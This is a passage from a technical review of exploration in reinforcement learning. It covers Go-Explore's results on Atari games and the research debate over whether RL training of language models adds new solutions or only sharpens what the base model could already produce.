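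Lucky routes do not seem to have been a serious obstacle on Atari. In eight of the 11 games that Ecoffet and colleagues took through both phases, the tested agent matched or beat the average search score. The largest proportional drop was on Gravitar, from 13,385 to 7,588. The test was fairly mild, however, because randomly repeated actions disturb an Atari game much less than fresh traffic disturbs a road crossing. Most of the earlier agents had also dealt with randomness throughout training, so their scores were somewhat harder to achieve.

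### How much the cells contributed

The 2019 search without game-specific knowledge depended on settings that suited Montezuma's Revenge. It found 22 rooms but no points on Pitfall! with the same 11-by-8 screens. Pitfall! has many places that look almost the same but require different actions, and the shrunken screens made them indistinguishable.

The 2021 version chooses the width, height and number of shades automatically, and revises them as the search goes on. It tries out different settings on a sample of recent screens and scores each by

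H / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

where n is the number of cells the settings produce and T is a target number. H measures how evenly the screens are spread over the cells, and equals 1 if every cell holds the same share. Settings that hit the target with an even spread score 1. Settings that produce five times too many cells score at most 0.45. With this change, the tested agent averaged 6,954 points on Pitfall! without game-specific knowledge, slightly above the human average of 6,463.

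Automatic cells address part of the objection, but the tested score on Montezuma's Revenge was still about 40 times higher with game-specific cells. Game-specific knowledge was also used to favor cells on the highest level reached so far and cells where the agent held the most keys. Go-Explore needed this knowledge to beat the human record, although the network that finally played the game received only the screen as input.

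An experiment with a simulated robot arm shows that well-designed cells alone are not enough. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and it earned a reward only for success. Go-Explore found successful routes for all four shelves, using 20 million frames per search. An agent with a count-based bonus on the same cells never earned the reward in 2 billion frames.

Ecoffet and colleagues examined 20 runs of the bonus agent to find out why. The agent discovered how to grasp the object in all 20, but in 18 it touched the object at least ten times as often as it grasped it, even though grasping usually earned a larger bonus. They take this as evidence of derailment, since the agent had found the grasp but could not reliably repeat it. The experiment does not separate the effect of returning first from the advantage of loading saved states, because Go-Explore did both.

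### Points from bugs

The search also found a bug in Montezuma's Revenge. After a particular series of actions, the character can stay indefinitely in the treasure room at the end of a level, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing. In 2019, 57 of 100 searches completed the first level, and the best route in 51 of those 57 used this bug, so the average search score of 57,439 is probably inflated.

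The bug does not affect the tested score of 43,763 in the same way. Before training, Ecoffet and colleagues discarded any route that had not reached the highest level in the archive. This removed the routes that used the bug, because a character caught in the treasure room can't advance. When the search used game-specific knowledge, it concentrated on new levels, so none of the best routes used the bug. They call the discovery a reminder of how powerful and creative optimization algorithms can be, and suggest using such searches to find faults in games before release.

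Another bug penalized high scores. The score counter rolls over at 1 million, and the Atari software counted this as a loss of a million points. The researchers fixed the bug for the 2021 paper. Without the fix, no agent could have learned to pass the human record.

### Later agents and the game as a test

DeepMind's Agent57 appeared shortly before the *Nature* paper and beat the human average on all 57 games of the Atari benchmark without restoring states. Its exploration bonus combines novelty within an episode with novelty across all of training, and it learns which balance of bonus and points works best in each game. On Montezuma's Revenge it scored 9,352 after 100 billion frames, in a version of the game without randomly repeated actions. It scored 18,756 on Pitfall!, where Go-Explore without game-specific knowledge scored 6,954.

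Mhammedi and Cohan, at Google Research, keep the saved states but drop the cells and the archive. Their method runs a group of players at once, all acting at random. A player that dies restarts from the position of the surviving player with the most points. Points are rare, so players often tie, and the method then picks the one on the least familiar screen, measured by RND's prediction error. If every player dies, the group goes back to earlier saved positions. After exploration, the backward algorithm turns the best routes into a policy.

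They report the highest scores so far on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Venture without game-specific knowledge. They also report that their search needs about a tenth as many steps as agents trained with an exploration bonus. Prediction error, which Burda and colleagues used as a reward, thus seems to help exploration more when it is used to choose where to search next.

Mhammedi and Cohan still treat Montezuma's Revenge as a standard test of exploration. A high score now means little unless readers know the rules the agent played under, especially whether it could restore saved states and whether its designers gave it knowledge of the game. Beating the average human is no longer a demanding goal, but methods still differ in whether they can do so efficiently, with random disturbances and without saved states.

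### When saved progress helps

The ten-step calculation carries over to a real task only if returning to a saved state takes little time or computation. In Pitfall! with game-specific cells, a full search took 4 billion frames, and replaying every route from the start would have taken about 1,060 billion. An emulator can restore a saved state with almost no computation. A half-written solution from a language model is just as easy to save, and some training methods start from such partial solutions, but a physical robot usually can't restore its surroundings to an earlier state.

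The search also depends on which states count as the same place. Cells that are too broad group new progress with places already visited, as happened on Pitfall!, while cells that are too narrow separate states that differ only trivially. When Ecoffet and colleagues increased the number of shades used to define cells in Pitfall! from eight to 16, the search reached up to 30 rooms instead of 22, but ran out of memory before scoring any points.

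Finally, failure has to be harmless. A character that walks into a trap during the search wastes at most 100 actions, and the next attempt starts from an intact saved state, so Go-Explore can make progress even if almost every random attempt fails. For machines that could break themselves or injure someone, Ecoffet and colleagues propose searching in a simulator first and transferring only the finished policy.

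## The case that the base model sets the ceiling

Game-playing agents such as RND and Go-Explore start from random button presses and can still end up beating most humans. Language models start from a base model, and Yue and colleagues argue that this starting point limits what they can find later.

According to this argument, nearly all rollouts follow patterns that the base model learned from text. A rollout that breaks with those patterns is usually nonsense, so it earns a reward of 0 and training makes it less likely. Some of these rollouts might be right, but too few to affect training much. On this view, reinforcement learning makes successful patterns more common, and the trained model solves only problems that the base model could already solve given enough attempts.

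### Crossing curves

If this is right, a base model should catch up with its trained version as the number of attempts per problem grows. Yue and colleagues tested this mostly on models that other teams had trained and published:

| Task | Starting models | Training project | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleRL-Zoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC 2023 |
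| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Problems with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EasyR1 | MathVista, MathVision |

(7B means 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.)

Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples. Base models often answer in the wrong format without examples, so this choice did not favour them. The temperature was 0.6, and top-p sampling at 0.95 excluded the least likely tokens at each step. Each attempt at a mathematics problem could run to 16,384 tokens. Each model made up to 128 attempts per problem on the larger mathematics benchmarks and up to 1,024 on AIME and AMC.

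On every mathematics benchmark, the trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and DAPO led by nearly 30 points with a single attempt but lost that lead as the number of attempts grew. The programming and image results followed the same pattern. The programming results are stronger evidence than the mathematics results, because a model is unlikely to pass a full set of program tests by luck, whereas it can guess a numerical answer.

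### Whether the solutions were already there

Crossing curves show only the net change, so Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On about 50 consecutive LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one the starting model missed. Yue and colleagues describe the problems the trained model solves as nearly a subset of those the base model solves.

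Success rates on individual problems changed in a similar way. On Minerva, training increased the number of problems with success rates near 100 per cent and the number at zero, and reduced the number at 10 or 20 per cent.

Another test looked at the solutions themselves, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model makes a given text. For a response of T tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of log P(token))

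where P(token) is the probability the model gives each token after the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Yue and colleagues took two AIME problems, generated 16 responses to each from the base model and 16 from the trained model, and calculated the base model's perplexity on all of them. The trained model's responses scored in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses. In other words, they looked like typical output of the base model.

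This is weaker evidence than the problem-by-problem comparison, partly because it rests on only two problems. Perplexity also averages over all tokens, so a single unusual step can have little effect on it. If a 1,000-token solution depended on one token with a probability of one in a million, that token would raise the perplexity by only about 1.4 per cent. A solution could therefore contain a real discovery and still have an ordinary perplexity.

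### Longer training and attempted cures

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms (PPO, GRPO, DAPO, Reinforce++, RLOO and ReMax) to rule out a fault in one training recipe. They trained on 2,000 competition problems and tested on 821 similar ones. Each training step used 128 problems, with eight rollouts per problem.

The choice among the six algorithms made little difference. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 10.2 per cent to between 23.8 and 28.1 per cent. Pass@256 ended between 67.0 and 69.7 per cent, compared with 69.1 per cent for the base model, and three of the algorithms matched or slightly exceeded the base model. Training of this length therefore did not change coverage much.

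Yue and colleagues define the sampling-efficiency gap as the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. If the base model is the upper limit, the gap measures how much of its potential training has left unused. On the test problems, the scores imply a gap of 41 to 45 points, depending on the algorithm. Sharpening alone could then more than double the trained models' accuracy. That estimate is optimistic because it requires near-certain success on every problem the base model solved even once in 256 attempts, including any it solved by luck. On the easier MATH500 problems, the gap was only about 21 to 23 points.

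They then continued the GRPO run to three times its original length:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems, while coverage fell on both. By step 450 the model had trained on each problem about 29 times. Part of the drop in coverage may therefore come from repeating a small set of problems, and a larger, more varied set might lower coverage less.

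The same arithmetic supports the ceiling argument. With eight rollouts per visit, 29 visits give each problem about 230 attempts over the whole run. A problem that the base model cannot solve in 256 attempts would probably never have earned a reward, unless training on other problems had first made it easier.

Yue and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the narrowing. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from eight to 32 improved pass@k slightly at large k, but the base model still scored higher. Because of the computation required, this run lasted only 220 steps, and accuracy had not levelled off. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model left pass@1 about the same but, oddly, made pass@128 much lower. Finally, because the trained model's output was less varied, they raised its sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's, for example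 from 0.6 to 0.9 on AMC 2023. This helped a little, but the trained model still scored lower than the base model, so reduced randomness explains only part of the loss.

Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, gave a different result. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and the resulting model clearly beat the base model at every number of attempts. A network of this size can evidently solve more problems than the base model does, so the limit is more likely to be the supply of solutions to learn from than the size of the network.

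However, different teams had trained the distilled model and the reinforcement-learning model on different data. In a more controlled comparison, *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on one set of problems, once by imitating written solutions and once with the reinforcement-learning algorithm DAPO. Over six mathematics benchmarks, with 256 attempts per problem, the imitation-trained model solved 101 problems that the base model had missed and missed 50 that the base model had solved. The DAPO model gained 48 and lost 112. It still did better with a single attempt per problem on MATH500, scoring 85.0 per cent compared with 78.2.

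### Counting gains and losses

Wu and colleagues sort correct solutions into four categories: those found by both the base model and the trained model, only by the trained model (expansion), only by the base model (shrinkage), or by neither. In practice, they count a question as solved if at least one attempt passes. They allow far more attempts than Yue and colleagues did. The 1.5B and 7B models had up to 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and 2,048 per question in other subjects, and the 14B models had half as many.

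Their main example is ProRL, a 1.5B model that Nvidia trained with unusually long reinforcement learning. Its base model was already a distilled one. These are the counts for ProRL and four larger models:

| Trained model | Both solved | Gained | Lost | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
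| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row. Some of the gains and losses are luck, because a question with a success rate near one in 8,192 can be solved in one test and missed in the next. But luck alone would produce roughly as many gains as losses, and ProRL has more than three losses for every gain.

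The size of the effect depends on the denominator. Wu and colleagues divide the 48 gains by all the questions ProRL solved, which gives a discovery rate of 2 per cent. But a model can only gain questions that its base model failed, and ProRL gained 5.7 per cent of those. It also lost 6.8 per cent of the questions its base model had solved. By the same calculation, the 7B AceReason model gained 4.4 per cent and lost 2.0 per cent. Several benchmarks left almost no room for gains, since the 1.5B base model had already solved 99.6 per cent of MATH500 and all of AMC 2023.

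The totals also leave out Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles that Wu and colleagues used to test the models separately. ProRL had been trained on puzzles of this kind, and on a few of them it stayed clearly ahead of its base model even at the largest number of attempts, but on others it fell behind. Given enough attempts, the base model solved every family-relationship puzzle in the test, while ProRL solved 88 per cent.

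Wu and colleagues also measured the entropy of the models' answers over 32 attempts, which is zero when every attempt gives the same answer and higher when the answers are more varied. ProRL's average answer entropy on mathematics was 0.66, about half its base model's 1.30, although its choice of individual tokens had become slightly more random. So more randomness in choosing tokens doesn't necessarily produce more varied answers. Still, a fall in answer entropy doesn't by itself show a loss of useful exploration, because when a question has one right answer, a model that gets it right more often will also give fewer different answers.

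### Why sampling favours what is already common

Wu and colleagues give a formal reason to expect reinforcement learning to preserve the base model's range of solutions instead of extending it. The updates use only responses the model has sampled. If the base model gave a correct response a probability of exactly zero, the model would never sample it, so training could never reward it.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real language models never give a response a probability of exactly zero. The softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities, gives every token a positive value. They therefore treat any response with a probability below a small threshold as unreachable. The threshold depends on the number of attempts. With 8,192 attempts, a success rate of about 0.00037 gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one success.

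The formal argument explains why gains should be rare, but it does not explain the losses. Suppose training maximizes the expected reward R minus a penalty of weight λ for drifting away from the base model. The best possible trained model then gives each response y the probability

P(y) = P_base(y) × e^(R(y)/λ) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every correct response gains by the same factor and every wrong one shrinks by the same factor. A base success rate of p becomes

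p × e^(1/λ) ÷ (p × e^(1/λ) + 1 − p)

which is never lower than p. If e^(1/λ) is 100, for example, a success rate of 0.1 per cent becomes 9.1 per cent. This ideal learner would lose no problems, and its pass@k would match or beat the base model's at every k.

Real training departs from this ideal because it works from a few samples at a time. If a model solves a problem by algebra in 10 per cent of its rollouts and by geometry in 1 per cent, about 57 per cent of groups of eight rollouts will contain a success by algebra and 8 per cent a success by geometry. Algebra gets most of the reinforcement, and because probabilities add up to 1, geometry can become rarer even though it works. The model still solves this problem, but if it also starts to use algebra more often on other problems, it may stop solving those that require geometry.

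Wu and colleagues followed a DAPO run through 300 steps, and their results are consistent with this gradual narrowing. At step 30, the model had gained 13 OlympiadBench problems and lost 22. By step 300, the totals were 5 gained and 61 lost.

### The cost of poor coverage

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies how much computation and data any learning algorithm needs when the base model rarely produces good responses. In the paper's setting, the learner receives prompts, draws responses from a model and requests scores for some of them. The paper measures computation by the number of responses drawn and data by the number of scores requested.

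They describe the base model with a coverage coefficient, a different quantity from the set of problems a model can solve:

C = the largest value of P_best(y | x) ÷ P_base(y | x)

over all prompts x and responses y, where P_best is the best policy under the same kind of drift penalty as above. If the best policy writes a certain proof half the time and the base model writes it once in 2,000 attempts, C is at least 1,000. Roughly speaking, C is the number of responses one must draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance. A small C therefore means good coverage.

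Their first theorem concerns algorithms that request scores for fewer than an eighth of all possible responses. On some problems, any such algorithm must draw a number of responses at least proportional to the smallest of

C, e^(1/(2λ)) and e^(λ²d/2)

where d is the number of adjustable parameters in their simplified model. The proof hides a single high-reward response that the base model rarely produces. The learner can keep drawing from the base model until that response appears, which takes about C draws. Or it can search through parameter settings for one that makes the response likely, which takes a number of draws exponential in d.

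Poor coverage does not have to raise the number of scores an algorithm needs. Foster and colleagues cite XPO, which adds an exploration bonus to a standard training objective. The number of scores it needs grows with d² and does not depend on C. But nobody knows how to carry out its updates efficiently, even in this simplified setting. A good exploration method might therefore reduce the number of answers that need checking without reducing the number the model has to write. That helps most when checking is slow or expensive, as with human judges. A program can usually check a final math answer quickly and cheaply, so the benefit there is smaller.

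Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that limits both the number of responses drawn and the number of scores requested when coverage is good. First it draws many pairs of responses from the base model and requests scores only for pairs that differ in a way its collection doesn't yet represent. The number of kinds of difference is limited, so it can draw far more responses without requesting many more scores. Then it repeatedly estimates the reward from the scores so far, draws more responses from the base model and tends to keep those with high estimated rewards. It ignores estimates for kinds of response that its collection doesn't cover well.

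The number of scores the algorithm needs grows with d², not C, while the number of responses grows in proportion to C, as the lower bound requires. Unlike an ordinary trained model, the result has to draw up to about C responses from the base model for every answer it gives. Each answer is a response the base model generated, so the algorithm is a selective search through the base model's output. Foster and colleagues prove that methods that explore only with ordinary trained policies cannot match the algorithm's efficiency, even when coverage is good.

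### Exploring one step at a time

The requirement becomes much weaker if the learner can explore from the middle of a response. Say a solution takes 100 steps, and at each one the best policy is twice as likely as the base model to make the right move. Over the whole solution the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, so the base model has almost no chance of producing it, but a learner that explores one step at a time only has to overcome a ratio of 2 at each step.

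Foster and colleagues show that an algorithm that explores at each token or short stretch of text can replace the coefficient for whole responses with one for single tokens. They call this multi-turn exploration. It relies on returning to a partial response and trying different continuations, much as Go-Explore returns to a saved game. It also requires that the best policy can be written as a token-by-token model of the simple kind they study. Yue and colleagues also recommend multi-turn methods, but they mean that a model acts in an environment and learns from its feedback over several rounds.

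All these theorems assume that the model's internal representation of each response is fixed and that learning changes only the weights on it, roughly like training only the last layer of a network. The lower bound is also a worst case, involving a hidden response that can be found only by trying it. Mathematics problems are rarely so isolated, because the techniques that solve one often help with another.

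### A practical limit

Every solution therefore has some chance of appearing during training, so the ceiling is not a logical limit, although that chance can be too small to matter. Measured coverage can also understate what training can reach. Both empirical studies tested models at a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, whereas Yue and colleagues trained at 1.0, which produces unusual responses more often.

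Learning that carries over between problems is the more important way around the limit. If a problem needs 20 correct steps and the base model gets each one right 70 per cent of the time, the model solves the whole problem about once in 1,250 attempts, so training on that problem alone would be slow to start. If practice on easier problems raises the rate per step to 90 per cent, the model succeeds 12 per cent of the time, and most groups of 16 rollouts will contain a success. The base model could already do every step involved. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for some of ProRL's gains, which came on puzzles where the base model could often do the parts but seldom put them together.

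Whether this counts as sharpening or expansion depends on the number of attempts. On a set of dice puzzles, ProRL's base model solved none within four attempts, 36 per cent within 256 and all of them within 8,192. The ProRL-trained model solved all of them within 32. This looks like a large expansion if the comparison stops at 256 attempts, but only sharpening if it extends to 8,192. Few users would generate thousands of attempts, especially without a way to tell which one is right, so a model can become far more useful without passing its base model's ceiling.

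The two studies show that, in published models from several teams, carry-over between problems was usually too weak to make up for the losses. None of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared raised pass@256 on the test problems by more than 0.6 points, and coverage fell when they trained longer with GRPO. The lack of expansion is therefore hard to attribute to a fault in one recipe. But the largest model had only 32 billion parameters, most of the runs used narrow sets of problems, and the longest run by Yue and colleagues repeated the same 2,000 problems for 450 steps. The studies leave open whether reinforcement learning on a larger scale could eventually overtake the base model.

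## The case that reinforcement learning can add new solutions

Some researchers who think reinforcement learning can expand coverage argue that the training runs behind these results were too short or drew too few rollouts per problem. Others argue that competition mathematics is a poor test, because base models were trained on so much of it that they already solve most of the problems in some attempts. These researchers' own experiments therefore train for longer, sample more, or use tasks that were rare in the starting model's training data.

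### Longer training

The best-known long training run produced ProRL, the 1.5B Nvidia model that lost more questions than it gained in Wu and colleagues' counts. According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), ProRL's developers argue that earlier studies usually stopped training after a few hundred steps, before the models had time to find new ways of reasoning.

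*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the recipe behind ProRL's second version. The model trained for 3,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and Reasoning Gym puzzles. Each step used 512 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of about 25 million rollouts, more than 50 times as many as in Yue and colleagues' longest run. Like *DAPO*, the recipe discards groups in which all rollouts fail or all succeed. It also periodically replaces the reference copy of the model, so the penalty for drifting from that copy does not tie the model to its starting point.

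When models were allowed many attempts, the clearest gains came on puzzles. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites as the main evidence for expanded ability ProRL's results on Reasoning Gym's letter-shaped puzzles, where the base model did poorly. Wu and colleagues' mixed results on Reasoning Gym also included a few clear gains. Long training therefore seems to have added solutions to some kinds of puzzle the model had practised, without preventing losses elsewhere.

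### When new solutions appear

Yao and colleagues offer a reason why the length of training might matter. They analyse a single token choice, in which each token v has a score, a probability π(v) that rises with the score, and an advantage A(v). Their formula for the expected change in the score simplifies to

change in score of v = η × π(v) × (A(v) − average advantage)

where η sets the size of each update and the average weights every token by its probability. A token with probability 0.001 therefore moves 500 times more slowly than one with probability 0.5 and the same advantage. A good but rare token hardly changes at first, while a common token that also works gains quickly.

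Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of three actions. One is common and earns a reward, another is rare and earns a larger reward, and the last earns nothing. Suppose the rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and the learner samples two actions at a time. Early on, it mostly compares the common action with the unrewarded one, so the common action gains probability. Yao and colleagues call this the exploitation stage and associate it with shrinking coverage. Once the common action has most of the probability, the learner occasionally compares it with the rare, better one. The average reward of that pair is 1.5, so the better action gets an advantage of +0.5 and the common one gets −0.5. Probability then moves towards the better action, in what they call the exploration stage.

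The argument is weak where it relies on a larger reward. A verifier gives every correct answer a reward of 1, so a common correct solution and a rare one in the same group have the same advantage, and neither becomes more likely relative to the other. Yao and colleagues reply that other factors in the update create differences among correct answers. The argument may be more convincing if we treat the actions as approaches to a problem, since an approach that leads to the right answer 90 per cent of the time has a higher average reward than one that succeeds 50 per cent of the time. But replacing one approach with a more reliable one expands coverage only if the new approach also solves problems that the model could not solve before.

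Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems. On AIME 2025, with 256 attempts per problem, standard GRPO and the base model each solved 14 of 30 problems. A version that learned only from below-average rollouts solved 20. Lowering the probability of a bad rollout spreads the freed probability over everything else the model might write, which keeps its answers varied. On AIME 2024, each of the four algorithms they tried solved 22 problems, and the base model solved 20. Both problem sets are small. The scores come from the end of training, so they don't show whether coverage first shrank and then grew.

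Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the opposite order in *Ring-Zero*. They trained a trillion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning, without first showing it worked solutions. Pass@1024, which they tracked during the early part of the run, rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 climbed throughout training. They call the first phase, when pass@1024 was rising, discovery and the second sharpening. After 3,600 steps, the model solved AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt 89 per cent of the time.

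The early rise in pass@1024 is an expansion by the definition used here, but the model may only have become better at using mathematics it already knew. Tang and colleagues note that a base model like theirs rarely writes out a derivation step by step. Learning to do so would let it solve more problems without new mathematical knowledge, and so would the growing limit on the length of its answers, which started at 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps. Tang and colleagues similarly argue that the discovery phase unlocks abilities that lay dormant after pretraining (the initial training on text), and that pretraining sets a "rigid upper bound" on what reinforcement learning can reach. All of this is compatible with a ceiling, as long as 1,024 samples from the base model don't always reveal where that ceiling is.

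Other runs do not settle whether new solutions appear early or late in training. In Wu and colleagues' DAPO run, the trained model had more newly solved problems early in training than at the end, which fits early discovery. In Yue and colleagues' longest run, however, coverage fell from the first measurement on. The starting model probably matters more than the number of training steps. A model that rarely writes out its reasoning can improve a lot quickly by learning to do so, whereas ProRL began with a distilled model that had already learned this from a stronger one.

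### More rollouts per problem

ProRL had stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. Liu and colleagues tested whether more rollouts per problem would improve it further. Their method, BroRL, uses 512 rollouts instead of 16. *The Invisible Leash?* has five authors, four of whom also worked on BroRL.

They justify this by analysing one update to one token choice. The update raises the probability of correct tokens in the sample and lowers that of wrong ones, and both effects increase the total probability of correct tokens. Tokens outside the sample can work against this. When the sampled tokens earn a positive reward on balance, the update pushes down every unsampled token, including the correct ones. The expected size of this effect for a token with probability p depends on

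p² × (1 − p)^N

where N is the number of samples and (1 − p)^N is the chance that the token appears in none of them. For p = 0.01, that chance is 85 per cent with 16 samples and 0.6 per cent with 512. Liu and colleagues also simulated a choice among 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct. With small samples, some correct tokens lost probability during training. With very large ones, none did.

This removes the cause of shrinkage for a single choice, but a solution is a sequence of thousands of choices. Even 512 rollouts leave nearly all correct solutions to a problem unsampled, so the result doesn't guarantee that those solutions keep their probability. A larger group also helps on hard problems because it is more likely to contain at least one success.

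To test the method on a real model, Liu and colleagues continued training from the stalled ProRL checkpoint in both ways:

| Continued training | Rollouts per problem | Hours | Mathematics | Code | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| ProRL, 535 more steps | 16 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| BroRL, 134 more steps | 512 | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
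| BroRL, 191 more steps | 512 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

BroRL did better on all three measures in less time, partly because it was more efficient. With 512 rollouts, 62 per cent of samples came from groups with both successes and failures, compared with 41 per cent with 16 rollouts, and the same hardware generated samples about twice as fast. On a few benchmarks neither method made steady progress, and Liu and colleagues suspect that 512 rollouts were still too few for some of the harder problems.

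BroRL concludes that the plateau came from too little exploration and was not a fundamental limit. A stalled run did improve again, but only slightly. Across more than 10,000 individual results, at about 140 hours of training for each run, BroRL's advantage in pass@1 was a third of a percentage point. The BroRL run also used a higher learning rate and fewer problems per step, so group size was not the only difference. Most importantly, pass@1 cannot distinguish sharpening from expansion, because even if the ceiling exists, more rollouts would be expected to help a model use what its base model could already do.

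### A task the starting model never solved

Sun and colleagues provide much stronger evidence of expansion. They wanted a task that the starting model could not have learned from text, so they adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game whose solutions existed only as images on old websites. The player builds a factory that sorts robots, each carrying a tape with a string of colours such as GGRBB. Sun and colleagues wrote new puzzles and invented a small programming language for describing the factory. One kind of instruction removes the first colour from the tape and branches on that colour, and another adds a colour to the end.

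In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a given pattern and reject the rest. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, solved none of 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. After reinforcement learning on 742 other puzzles from the same family, it solved all 100.

With the usual all-or-nothing reward for passing every test, training made no progress because every group was an all-fail group. Sun and colleagues therefore trained in two stages, with 48 puzzles and 16 rollouts per puzzle at each step. In the first stage, the reward was the share of tests a program passed. If one program passes six tests out of ten and another passes three, the update can reinforce the better one even though both are wrong. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps. By then the model could produce a fully correct program, but less than 1 per cent of the time.

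In the second stage they switched to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose sharply and ended near 100 per cent. They call this jump grokking, which means a sudden improvement after a long time without visible progress. A long plateau is plausible when successes are this rare. For example, if 1 program in 10,000 were correct, training with 768 rollouts per step would produce about one success every 13 steps.

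Partial reward, based on the share of tests passed, first showed the model which attempts were on the right track, as saved progress does for a player in a ten-step game. The all-or-nothing reward then trained it to produce full solutions. Neither reward worked alone, and training on partial reward throughout left the rate of full solutions below 0.01 per cent.

Sun and colleagues also made the jump happen earlier. In one method, they stored successful programs and added up to three of them to later groups on the same puzzle, although the model then took longer to reach its final level. In another, they showed the model which tests its program had failed and let it continue writing. The jump then came even earlier, but training became less stable, and the model often repeated its original wrong solution.

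The starting model failed at least 12,800 times in a row on the test puzzles, so its average success rate was probably no higher than about 0.023 per cent. But a model that succeeded 0.02 per cent of the time on each puzzle would solve about 80 per cent of them within 8,192 attempts, the number Wu and colleagues used. The result therefore counts as expansion at 128 attempts but might be sharpening at 8,192.

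A more serious objection is that the result is narrow. All the test puzzles came from the family the model had trained on, so a general method for finding a pattern in a tape would solve them all. The experiment shows that a model can learn one new procedure thoroughly, but not that training on a broad mixture of problems produces many such discoveries. Sun and colleagues warn that a large mixture gives any single hard problem too few attempts.

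### Combining skills

A model might also reach new solutions by combining skills it already has. If it can do two steps separately but never does one after the other, reinforcement learning could teach it to combine them without teaching it either step.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied this with functions that transform strings. As a made-up example, g might reverse a string and f might double its last letter, so that f(g(abc)) is cbaa. According to the published data, the model first learns the functions by fine-tuning on example answers, then goes through reinforcement learning on either single functions (level 1) or pairs (level 2). A test set goes up to level 8. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model can acquire new skills during reinforcement learning by composing old ones.

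*Composition-RL* (2026) provides similar evidence from training on pairs of mathematics problems in which the answer to the first is needed to solve the second. On chains of three problems, a 4B model trained this way averaged 69.4 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent for one trained on separate problems. For a 30B model, the figures were 78.4 and 58.5 per cent. These are average accuracies, and the models trained on separate problems already solved many of the chains, so the gains may be largely sharpening. The results do show that training on two-problem chains improves performance on three-problem chains.

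Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied what carries over using Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They represented each expression as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models solved problems with more numbers than they had trained on and used tree shapes they had not seen. The models mastered shallow, balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deep, lopsided ones. They remained unreliable on expressions with most of the operations on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)), even compared with other expressions of the same depth.

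Results are much worse when a model practises the skills only separately. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on individual mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69 per cent, but in almost all cases the models failed at problems that required two of those skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on composed tasks also improves the individual skills, but training on individual skills may not be enough for composed tasks.

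Programming seems to be an exception. Sun and colleagues trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls, with separate problems for features such as gravity and moving walls. After training, it solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined some of these features in new ways, up from almost none. They suggest that combining simulations mostly means merging pieces of code, whereas combining mathematical skills can require a new idea. The model still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as those where balls must follow a perfectly repeating path.

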